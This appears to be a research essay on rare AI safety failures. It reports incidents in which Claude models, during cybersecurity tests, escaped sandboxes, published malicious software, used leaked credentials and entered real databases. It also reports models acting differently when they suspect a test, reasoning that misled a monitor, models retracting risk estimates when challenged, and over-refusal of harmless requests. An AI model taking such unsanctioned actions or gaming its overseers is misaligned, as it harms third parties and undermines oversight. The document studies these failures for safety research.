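Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes the incidents and its later experiments on the models. In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration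 error had left access open.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. After reaching the real internet, it published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new software. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a company's database. During the incident, it mostly described its surroundings as a simulation.

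Such failures were extremely rare in the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million, and the search found no other cases as serious. But the first stage found signs of internet access in only about 2% of the transcripts, so in most of them a model had little opportunity to fail in this way.

The failure was much more common when the model had the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a similar test with internet access deliberately switched on. This situation was rare, but according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth.

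### Whether a check was missing or overridden

A careful person doing one of these tests would stop if they found that a target might be real. Mythos 5 may have lacked any such check, or it may have had one that something else overrode.

Anthropic tested whether the model could recognize real systems by showing separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the run, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labeled evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the copies were answering a direct question and hadn't read that there was no internet access. Still, the model could evidently tell many real systems from fake ones.

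However, noticing that a system might be real had little effect on the model's actions. Anthropic edited the evidence to look more real, then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, as before.

The earlier formula for refusal rates helps to interpret this result. Let *d* be the share of replays in which the model notes that its target may be real, *c* the chance that it then holds back, and *u* the chance that it holds back otherwise. If *c* and *u* stay the same, raising *d* by 0.77 changes the share of replays in which it holds back by

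0.77 × (*c* − *u*)

That share barely changed, so *c* and *u* must have been about equal. This means the model was about as likely to hold back when it noted the possibility as when it didn't.

Certainty had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

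A reminder to use only the systems named in the task also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its context, 55% after one turn of its own work, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues mainly because it has already started, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. Models that continue a harmful answer after a prefill behave similarly.

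These results suggest that the check was present but overridden. The model could stop only in response to an explicit statement or a new instruction. It seems to have had no habit of questioning, unprompted, whether its surroundings were real, and it never tested this systematically.

Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model hadn't written down, using a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. For 44 of those actions, the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can produce false explanations.

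### Different failures in other models

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. When researchers interrupted replays to ask, 89% of the time it said that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model touched the company's system in about 69% of replays. This fell to 23% when a notice in the system prohibited access, and to zero when the user prohibited it in a message.

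Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. Yet when researchers asked who had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's systems, it always admitted that it had none.

An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Later it recognized a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of a working check. The model always backed off when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the target was simulated.

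The same model abandoned its task in every replay when its original target went offline and the instructions let it quit without penalty. Its persistence may have depended partly on lacking an approved way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the command didn't work.

### Why "simulated" may be a good guess in training

Training on average loss may help explain why the models so readily called their surroundings simulated. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. If one environment in 10,000 is real, and a model sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one, the chance that its environment is real is still only about 1%.

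"Simulated" is then the best guess, but a 1% chance of attacking a stranger's computer may be far too high. A training objective that rewards correct guesses and completed tasks doesn't account for this risk unless it also penalizes the possible harm. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% instead of stopping. Across all the cases in which the model had acknowledged some chance of harm, when challenged it took back what it had said 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

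Anthropic found a milder version of the same reasoning in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model correctly concluded that a website or application was simulated and used this to justify reckless or dishonest acts. This became less common during training, so training doesn't seem to have directly rewarded it. Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause, though it now thinks it was a mistake to leave out some tasks that rewarded the model for stopping.

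### Long conversations with people in distress

Safeguards can also weaken in long conversations, which are a much more common situation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable as conversations got longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that went against its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI reported later that year that an updated model was more reliable in long conversations.

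In OpenAI's example, the first reply shows that the model can recognize the danger and respond suitably, so the later failure is unlikely to come from a shortage of training conversations about suicide. Safety training may include many conversations about distress but few that last a hundred messages.

Length alone may not be the cause either, since the reasoning models in an earlier section usually responded safely to explicit harmful requests even in very long texts. The content of the conversation may matter more. Researchers could test this by having a simulated user first mention suicidal intent late in a long conversation about something else. If the model still responded well, the weakening in the original conversations would more likely come from the earlier messages about distress, or the model's replies to them, than from length.

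### What a lower failure rate can hide

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of the Mythos 5 incident. At release, Anthropic reported that the model's overall level of misaligned behavior was low and similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. The company then built simulations of the incidents. In one, which gave models a task they couldn't complete within its limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In another, which tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox (a restricted computing environment) during ordinary coding work, the rate was 59% for Mythos 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

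A result of zero in one test doesn't show that a model will never do something. Anthropic reports that an external tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it.

The decline continued with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it was less inclined to escape in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

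Several internal changes could have produced this large improvement in behavior. The new model may be better at recognizing a boundary, or more likely to stop at one it recognizes. It may be less persistent in pursuing the task, or skilled enough to finish without crossing the boundary. It may also behave differently because it treats the situation as a possible test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2's outputs raised this possibility more often than those of other recent Claude models.

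If a model suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios, its overall failure rate is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

where *a* is its failure rate when it suspects a test and *b* its rate when it doesn't. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose that the same were true in the sandbox scenarios. If suspicion made no difference, *b* would be 3.1%, but if the model never crossed the boundary when suspicious, *b* would be about 78%. The second figure is an extreme case, not an estimate, but the overall rate fits both.

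Suspecting that an environment is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so they might behave better in the real world than they did in the test. A model may become more reckless if it thinks nobody can be hurt, but more careful if it thinks it is being graded.

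XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. The simulated incident provides some evidence that more than one thing changed. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their environment was fake, and they caused severe harm less often when they did reach that conclusion. To learn which mechanisms changed in Mythos 5.2, researchers would have to separately vary the evidence that the environment is real, that the action is permitted, and that the model is being tested, as Anthropic did for some of these factors in the older models.

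METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was similarly cautious about Anthropic's evidence as a whole. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

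The review was fairly brief, predated Mythos 5.2, and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes, and that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

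METR also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, and the incidents exposed one such weakness. A monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behavior flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it was included. The reasoning repeatedly and mistakenly described the environment as simulated, which kept the monitor from reporting the harmful actions.

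### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If a failure is too rare to appear in an ordinary test, researchers can estimate how often it will occur from the model's probability of failing on each query, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, even if the model refuses it in the test.

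The researchers concentrate on the queries with the highest probabilities, since much of the risk often comes from these. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large *n*,

ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) = *A* − *B* · ln *n*

They fit the constants *A* and *B* to the ten highest values in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

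Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. Then −ln *Q* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in *n*, the worst query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. These estimates require testing only 1,000 queries.

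Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. In one set of experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used up to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time.

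The method relies on only ten of the test queries, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test. It also requires future queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries. Most of the experiments used a convenient substitute for a harmful answer, such as the probability of one particular sentence.

Estimating even one small elicitation probability takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 samples each.

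To need fewer samples, the researchers used a method called importance sampling. They changed a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

estimated risk = average of *h* × (*P* / *U*)

*h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and *P* and *U* are the probabilities that the original model and the unsafe version, respectively, produce that exact response. For example, suppose 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely under that version as under the original. The estimated risk is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 0.0001, which means that sampling directly from the original model would produce an average of one harmful response per 10,000. In tests, this method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

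For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues built the unsafe versions with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. The method should therefore work best for failures that resemble what a model does when that direction is weak. If a failure has a different cause, the unsafe version may rarely produce it, and a small sample could miss it.

A third method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive responses. The method might take the most extreme 10% of cases, generate more cases like them, and then take the most extreme 10% of those. Five such steps would reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. The researchers caution that their results depend on the artificial distribution of prompts they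 chose and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in everyday use.

### What frequencies reveal about mechanisms

An average failure rate is weak evidence about the mechanism behind a behavior. A model that fails once in 10,000 responses may have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on every query, or it may always fail on one query in 10,000 and never on the others. The first pattern would suggest a generally reliable mechanism with occasional random errors, and the second a mechanism that doesn't cover certain queries. Measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a failure, can distinguish the two.

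Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to make it more effective, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A mechanism that responded only to a request's meaning shouldn't vary so much, so this result suggests that the mechanism depends on wording, as one would expect from a patch. Researchers would still need probes and interventions to tell whether the model detects harm poorly or detects it but doesn't reliably refuse.

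These estimates also can't cover situations nobody thought to include. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. A forecast based on its earlier exercises could have estimated how often models would fail in many more exercises like them, but it would have had no data on the situation Mythos 5 encountered.

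## Whether training on worst cases builds better mechanisms

If safety mechanisms are thin because training rewards average performance, a different training objective should produce different mechanisms. Better scores on safety tests aren't enough to show this, because extending a patch to more cases could also raise them. A larger patch should help mainly with the forms of harmful request that developers added to training, and it should make the model refuse more harmless requests that resemble them. A broader or better-connected mechanism should also help with forms left out of training, with few extra false refusals.

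### Three objectives

Let *p* again be how often each situation occurs and *ℓ* the model's average loss in it. A developer could minimize any of these:

expected loss = *p*₁*ℓ*₁ + *p*₂*ℓ*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*ℓ*ₙ

reweighted loss = *w*₁*p*₁*ℓ*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂*ℓ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ*ℓ*ₙ

worst-case loss = the largest of *ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂, …, *ℓ*ₙ

The developer chooses the weights *w*. The assistant in the first section failed on 5% of ordinary requests, and always failing on the one-in-ten-million dangerous request barely changed its expected loss. If the developer gives the dangerous request a weight of one million, always failing on it raises the reweighted loss from 0.05 to 0.15. The same failure raises the worst-case loss from 0.05 to 1.

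Frequency has no effect on the worst-case loss. Training would focus only on the dangerous request until its failure rate fell to 5%, but after that the loss would not favor reducing that rate further unless harmful failures counted for more.

Training on worst cases also requires someone to list the situations it should cover. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) sorts training examples into groups and minimizes the loss of the worst group, because guarding against every possible shift in the data can produce overly pessimistic models. But the loss is still averaged within each group. Suppose the assistant fails only on an unfamiliar form that makes up 1% of dangerous requests. The average loss for dangerous requests is then 0.01, lower than the 0.05 for ordinary requests, so worst-group training does nothing to correct the failure.

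### Parts of a model that training never uses

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for worst-case training in 2018, saying that a powerful system with good average performance on its training data could still do irreversible damage in a single failure. He was mainly concerned with failures in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, rather than ordinary mistakes. He discussed three remedies: adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that cause failures and training on them; proving that no such inputs exist; and looking inside the model.

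His hope for the last of these rests on the claim that gradient descent improves a part of a model only through what that part does in training. A part that never or very rarely does anything in training therefore can't be intelligent. So a competent harmful act must use parts that also run during training under other conditions, where researchers can study them.

By the same reasoning, protective parts that a network used only in rare emergencies couldn't be sophisticated either. Competent protection would have to come from parts that ordinary training uses, as the borrowing view holds. This fits the studies of refusal, in which models often recognized harm well but the link from recognition to refusal was crude, because pretraining exercises recognition constantly while safety training exercises the link only on the forms of request it includes.

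Harmful behavior may have an advantage over stopping, because reckless pursuit of a task uses planning skills that training exercises all the time, while stopping depends on a link that training may seldom exercise. If so, worst-case training should help by exercising that link more often and in more varied conditions.

The argument doesn't establish how intelligent a rarely used part of a network can be. The backdoors described earlier suggest that a few hundred examples can teach a model to recognize a phrase and connect it to general-purpose mechanisms. Recognizing a phrase takes very little intelligence, but it can have large effects, good or bad, when it triggers those mechanisms.

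### Why extra weight can wear off

Reweighting is the easiest change to make, and it works in the theory of Huang and colleagues, because a large enough weight gives a rare feature priority over the others. But that theory assumes the network has too little capacity to represent every feature. If a network can fit all its training data, it doesn't have to trade one example off against another, so every *ℓ* can approach zero, and so can the reweighted loss, whatever the weights are.

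Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of them made no noticeable difference. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned a language model to recognize paraphrases.

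The shape of the usual loss explains why. Let *m* be the margin, meaning how far the score for the right answer exceeds the score for the wrong one. When the margin is large, the loss is about e⁻ᵐ, and a weight of *w* changes it to

*w* · e⁻ᵐ = e^−(*m* − ln *w*)

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5, which matters a great deal if the margin is 5 but very little if it is 500.

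In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to this exponential shape, not to the size of the network. They show that weights keep their effect when the loss falls as a power of the margin. If the loss is 1/*m*², for example, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 16, which matters however large the margin grows. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameter values also restores some of the effect, but a weight's effect then depends on the strength of that otherwise unrelated penalty.

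This is more of a problem for safety fine-tuning than for pretraining. No model can predict every word of ordinary text, so pretraining always involves trade-offs, but a model can fit a small set of refusals almost perfectly. Giving examples extra weight also doesn't add new ones.

Worst-group training has a similar weakness. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* found that without strong regularization (penalties or limits that discourage memorizing), large networks can do well on the worst group's training examples and much worse on new examples from the same group. Such a network has memorized the rare examples instead of learning a mechanism that works for the whole group.

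When worst-group training works, it seems to change how a network uses its features more than it changes the features themselves. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared networks trained the ordinary way with networks trained by worst-group methods, after retraining only the last layer of each. Most of the difference between them disappeared. For instance, a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them may already represent the shape of a cow and only need to rely on it more.

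This is fairly good news for refusal. If models already represent harm but don't reliably act on it, they may mostly need a better weighting of their existing features. Reweighting wouldn't help with a danger for which the model has no useful features. Those classifiers are also much simpler than a chat model, so the result may not carry over.

### Training a model to turn back

Adversarial and worst-case methods can also change the training data. Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, tried to extend its effect by training on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the chat version of Llama 2 learned to refuse from the start. The other half, it learned to refuse after the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, with *k*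 chosen at random from 1 to 100. The objective was

0.2 × (loss on the refusal after *k* harmful tokens) + 0.8 × (loss on ordinary answers)

After this training, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% following a five-token harmful opening, and from 57.0% to 4.5% following a 40-token one. Its predictions deep into harmful answers also diverged much more from the base model's. On a test of general helpfulness, its win rate against a reference model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

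Part of this improvement carried over to cases that weren't in the new training data. On one set of requests, optimized adversarial prompts succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe. A patch that only handled interrupted answers probably wouldn't help in all of these cases.

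Zhang and colleagues later tested the same kind of training with much longer openings. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a version of Gemma 2 9B with the deeper training refused 58.1% of the time on one set of requests, compared with 0.4% for the untreated model. On three other sets, the version with the deeper training refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training only moves the point of failure further into the response.

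Their results also support a more favorable reading. Five hundred tokens is five times the longest opening in Qi and colleagues' recipe. If the Gemma version used the same range, it had learned something that partly generalized, because a rule that covered only the trained lengths would have failed almost completely. But a model that stopped whenever it was writing something harmful wouldn't lose so much of its ability to stop as the opening got longer. Also, Qi and colleagues counted harmful answers, while Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, which could miss a response that became harmless without an explicit refusal.

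Zhang and colleagues got more refusals from untreated Gemma by reinserting the marker that begins a reply. The deeper training therefore seems to have strengthened the link between recognizing harm and refusing, but without making full use of the model's ability to recognize harm.

### From easy examples to hard ones

The order of the examples can matter too. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started with three models whose built-in safeguards had already been removed, so that all safe behavior would have to come from the new training. They used pairs of safe and unsafe responses and scored each pair by

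margin = similarity of the model's own response to the safe one − its similarity to the unsafe one

The researchers divided the pairs into three stages from easy to hard, counting a pair as easy if the model's own response was already closer to the safe one. Within each stage, they introduced harder pairs gradually. Ordinary preference training penalizes a model for moving far from a fixed reference model, but the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model after each stage.

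On three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training data, the average rate of harmful responses was 23.5% with ordinary preference training and 9.9% with the curriculum. The false refusal rate stayed near zero. Introducing harder pairs gradually, without stages or changes of reference, accounted for 9.7 points of the 13.6-point drop in harmful responses, so the curriculum didn't work only by letting the model move further from its starting point.

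The researchers also measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at each position in a response:

suppression = log(probability before training) − log(probability after training)

Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 with ordinary training to 9.0 with the curriculum. With natural logarithms, a suppression of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely.

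Kumar and colleagues describe this as deeper alignment, but total suppression over the response rose even more, by about three times. The curriculum seems to have strengthened suppression at nearly every position without shifting it toward later ones. A model that suppresses particular unsafe words could also still choose others, so the tests with harmful openings are better evidence that it can recover from a harmful answer. In those tests, Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers 23.5% of the time after the curriculum, compared with 60.0% after ordinary training.

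The results by type of harm are more direct evidence about rarity. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training requests accounted for 39% of the test requests. Harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5% on these rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% on more common ones. The drop in percentage points was larger for the rare categories, but the rate fell by about three-quarters in both groups. If training had produced a separate fix for each category, the common ones should have improved more. The similar relative gains suggest that the curriculum strengthened something the categories share.

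Common categories still had fewer failures, so rarity continued to matter. The result is also limited to known types of harm with at least some training examples. The researchers didn't look for the internal parts responsible.

### Training without the main refusal direction

A more direct way to improve a mechanism is to make the model practice without it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, begin with a general worst-case objective for a model's activations. Let *H* be the activations for a harmful request, *δ* a disturbance of limited size, and *z* a score for how strongly the model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Training should then

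maximize the average over requests of [the minimum over *δ* of *z*(*H* + *δ*)]

Finding the worst disturbance for every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers removed the refusal direction from the activations for some of the harmful training examples and trained the model to refuse anyway. In a preliminary test, disturbances along this direction in the last few layers were among the most damaging of 100. The other 99 were random, so there could be much worse ones.

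They recalculated the direction every four training steps. Otherwise, a model might pass the training by moving refusal to a new direction that was just as easy to remove. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a related method that keeps the direction fixed, because recalculating it during training gave unstable results. That method reportedly improves safety too, but it does less to discourage the model from moving refusal to a new direction.

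When the refusal direction was removed during testing, the new training cut the rate of harmful answers from 53.3% to 10.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 92.8% to 18.8% for Gemma 7B. Training on the same examples without removing the direction lowered the rates only to 50.8% and 44.2%, so most of Llama's improvement and about a third of Gemma's came from removing the direction during training rather than from the additional refusals.

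In sample responses from the trained Llama model, removing the direction still produced a friendly, compliant-sounding first sentence, but the model then declined or explained the danger. Refusal in these examples no longer depended on the opening words. Yu and colleagues appear to have given the model additional routes from recognizing harm to refusing, which is a better connection in the sense used here.

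The mechanism didn't become equally broad. The remaining failures often involved adversarial prompts that pushed the model into another language or slang. The researchers had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied instructions.

Other worst-case methods can have nearly the opposite effect on the structure of refusal. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. The first had ordinary safety training. The second was also trained with adversarial disturbances to its input representations, and the third with adversarial disturbances to its activations at the fourth layer, a method called latent adversarial training. In the third model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests,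 compared with about 54% in the first. The researchers had expected latent adversarial training to spread refusal over more directions.

They then removed each model's own refusal direction. The ordinary model still refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the model trained with disturbed inputs refused 38.1%, and the model trained with disturbed activations (latent adversarial training) refused 16.9%. The difference between 20.4% and 16.9% could be due to chance, but latent adversarial training clearly didn't create strong backup routes. Abbas and colleagues propose that it produced a more precise representation of refusal, which would also be easier to remove. Ablation can't show whether the concept behind the direction improved, and the same limit applies to compactness in general.

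The training method therefore affects the mechanism, but "worst-case" covers methods with quite different effects. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, which compared three other methods in three models. Fine-tuning on written reasons for each safety decision consistently produced a distinct kind of refusal computation. None of the methods kept refusal from being concentrated in a few fragile parts while also preserving general ability and letting developers correct the model's behavior with small edits.

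### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also become safer by refusing more of everything. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace false refusals to cues in safety training examples that come to trigger refusal, including some unrelated to harm. For instance, if harmful examples often asked for step-by-step instructions, a model might start refusing to explain how to fix a bicycle step by step.

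*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested two safety-tuned versions of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both responded safely to every harmful request that the text stated outright, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful purpose. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other. The models refused more requests that looked dangerous, including harmless ones, but still missed some dangerous requests that didn't look dangerous, as one would expect from a larger patch.

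The prompts in such tests are harmless requests chosen to sound alarming, so false refusals would be much rarer in everyday use. But if a service received a billion requests a day, a hundred of them dangerous, raising the false refusal rate by even 0.1 percentage points would cause it to refuse about a million more harmless requests each day.

The deeper refusal training does not seem to have increased false refusals. Gemma refused 14.0% of harmless but alarming prompts before the training and 12.8% after it. Yu and colleagues also found little change in Llama and Gemma. Their Mistral model's compliance with such prompts fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, but it fell by the same amount when they trained the model without removing the refusal direction. Their training data included 150 such prompts, which may have kept false refusals low.

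### Failures that nobody finds

Adversarial training can include only failures that someone finds. Christiano gave a hypothetical example in which finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. Testers would find the 20th after about 12 days and the 30th after 34 years. But if a service's users used it for a combined billion seconds a day, they could run into the 30th in about a day.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports an early attempt to measure progress on this problem, in a project Christiano proposed. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a separate classifier with 304 million parameters had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Over three rounds, the researchers added training examples that the classifier had wrongly accepted. Contractors wrote some, another model paraphrased them, and contractors then wrote more using a tool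 that suggested word changes.

The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Training on earlier kinds of adversarial example also helped against later ones, so the classifier learned more than the specific examples. The new failures tended to be milder, with an injury implied rather than stated.

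Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that most of these failures came from existing weaknesses that previous rounds hadn't found, not from side effects of the training. The classifier had become broader, but when the researchers searched for failures themselves, using different strategies from the contractors, they still found cases of direct injury that it missed.

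An ordinary test would have shown none of this, because every version missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 new samples. The low failure rate depended on a very cautious threshold that rejected about a quarter of harmless samples, which was acceptable only because the generator could write another continuation.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives further reasons why adversarial training can fall short. Users may try inputs the testers didn't consider, and some will search for failures with more resources than the testers had. A sufficiently capable model might also deliberately behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

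### Training on estimated tail risk

Conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction *α* of cases, is one compromise between average and worst-case loss. It equals the expected loss when *α* is 1. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that worst-case reinforcement learning can be seen as the limit as *α* approaches zero.

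A tail average helps with rare dangers only if the loss is larger for more dangerous failures. Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of ordinary requests and every failure counts as a loss of 1. The worst 1% of cases then consists entirely of failures, so its average is 1 whether or not the assistant handles the dangerous request correctly. If a dangerous failure counts as 1,000 instead, failing on that request every time raises the tail average to about 1.01.

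The effect also depends on whether the worst cases are selected from the responses to each prompt or from all prompts together. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an existing method that selects the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. If one response in 10,000 to a common prompt is harmful, training on only the worst 1% gives that response a hundred times as much weight. But a rare prompt is still weighted only by its frequency.

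Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, train models on forecasts of rare failures. They build on the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues from the previous section. Their training loss compares its predictions with the highest risks in a larger set of cases:

sum over *j* of *w*ⱼ × (predicted *j*th-highest risk − actual *j*th-highest risk)²

Minimizing this loss makes failures more predictable, but not necessarily less common. Models often reduced the loss by getting worse on the easier cases until the forecasts matched, so the researchers blocked updates that would raise the risk on any case.

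In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid on which about one layout in 700 was full of traps. A small test set usually contained no such layout, while the larger set contained about three. The new forecast-based training cut the agent's worst-case regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for training directly to reduce risk. In another experiment, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely, but the forecast-based training changed the model's ordinary behavior less than a hundredth as much as the direct training did.

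Such a small side effect is encouraging, but either a precise mechanism or a narrow patch could produce it. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and layouts, but the rare types of failure were already in the training data. They didn't examine the models' internals, and they describe the experiments as deliberately small.

The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate risk without finding any failures, by modeling how activations are distributed in each layer. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate, even though nobody had seen the catastrophe. The estimate depends heavily on independence, because if the 20 features always occurred together, the probability would be 1%.

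When the center published the proposal in 2024, its methods hadn't yet outperformed importance sampling. One obstacle was that the statistical model of the activations is also trained on average loss. A feature for lethality might be crucial for estimating the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical activations, so the statistical model could leave it out. The researchers wanted a loss more sensitive to such features and listed defining one as a major open question.
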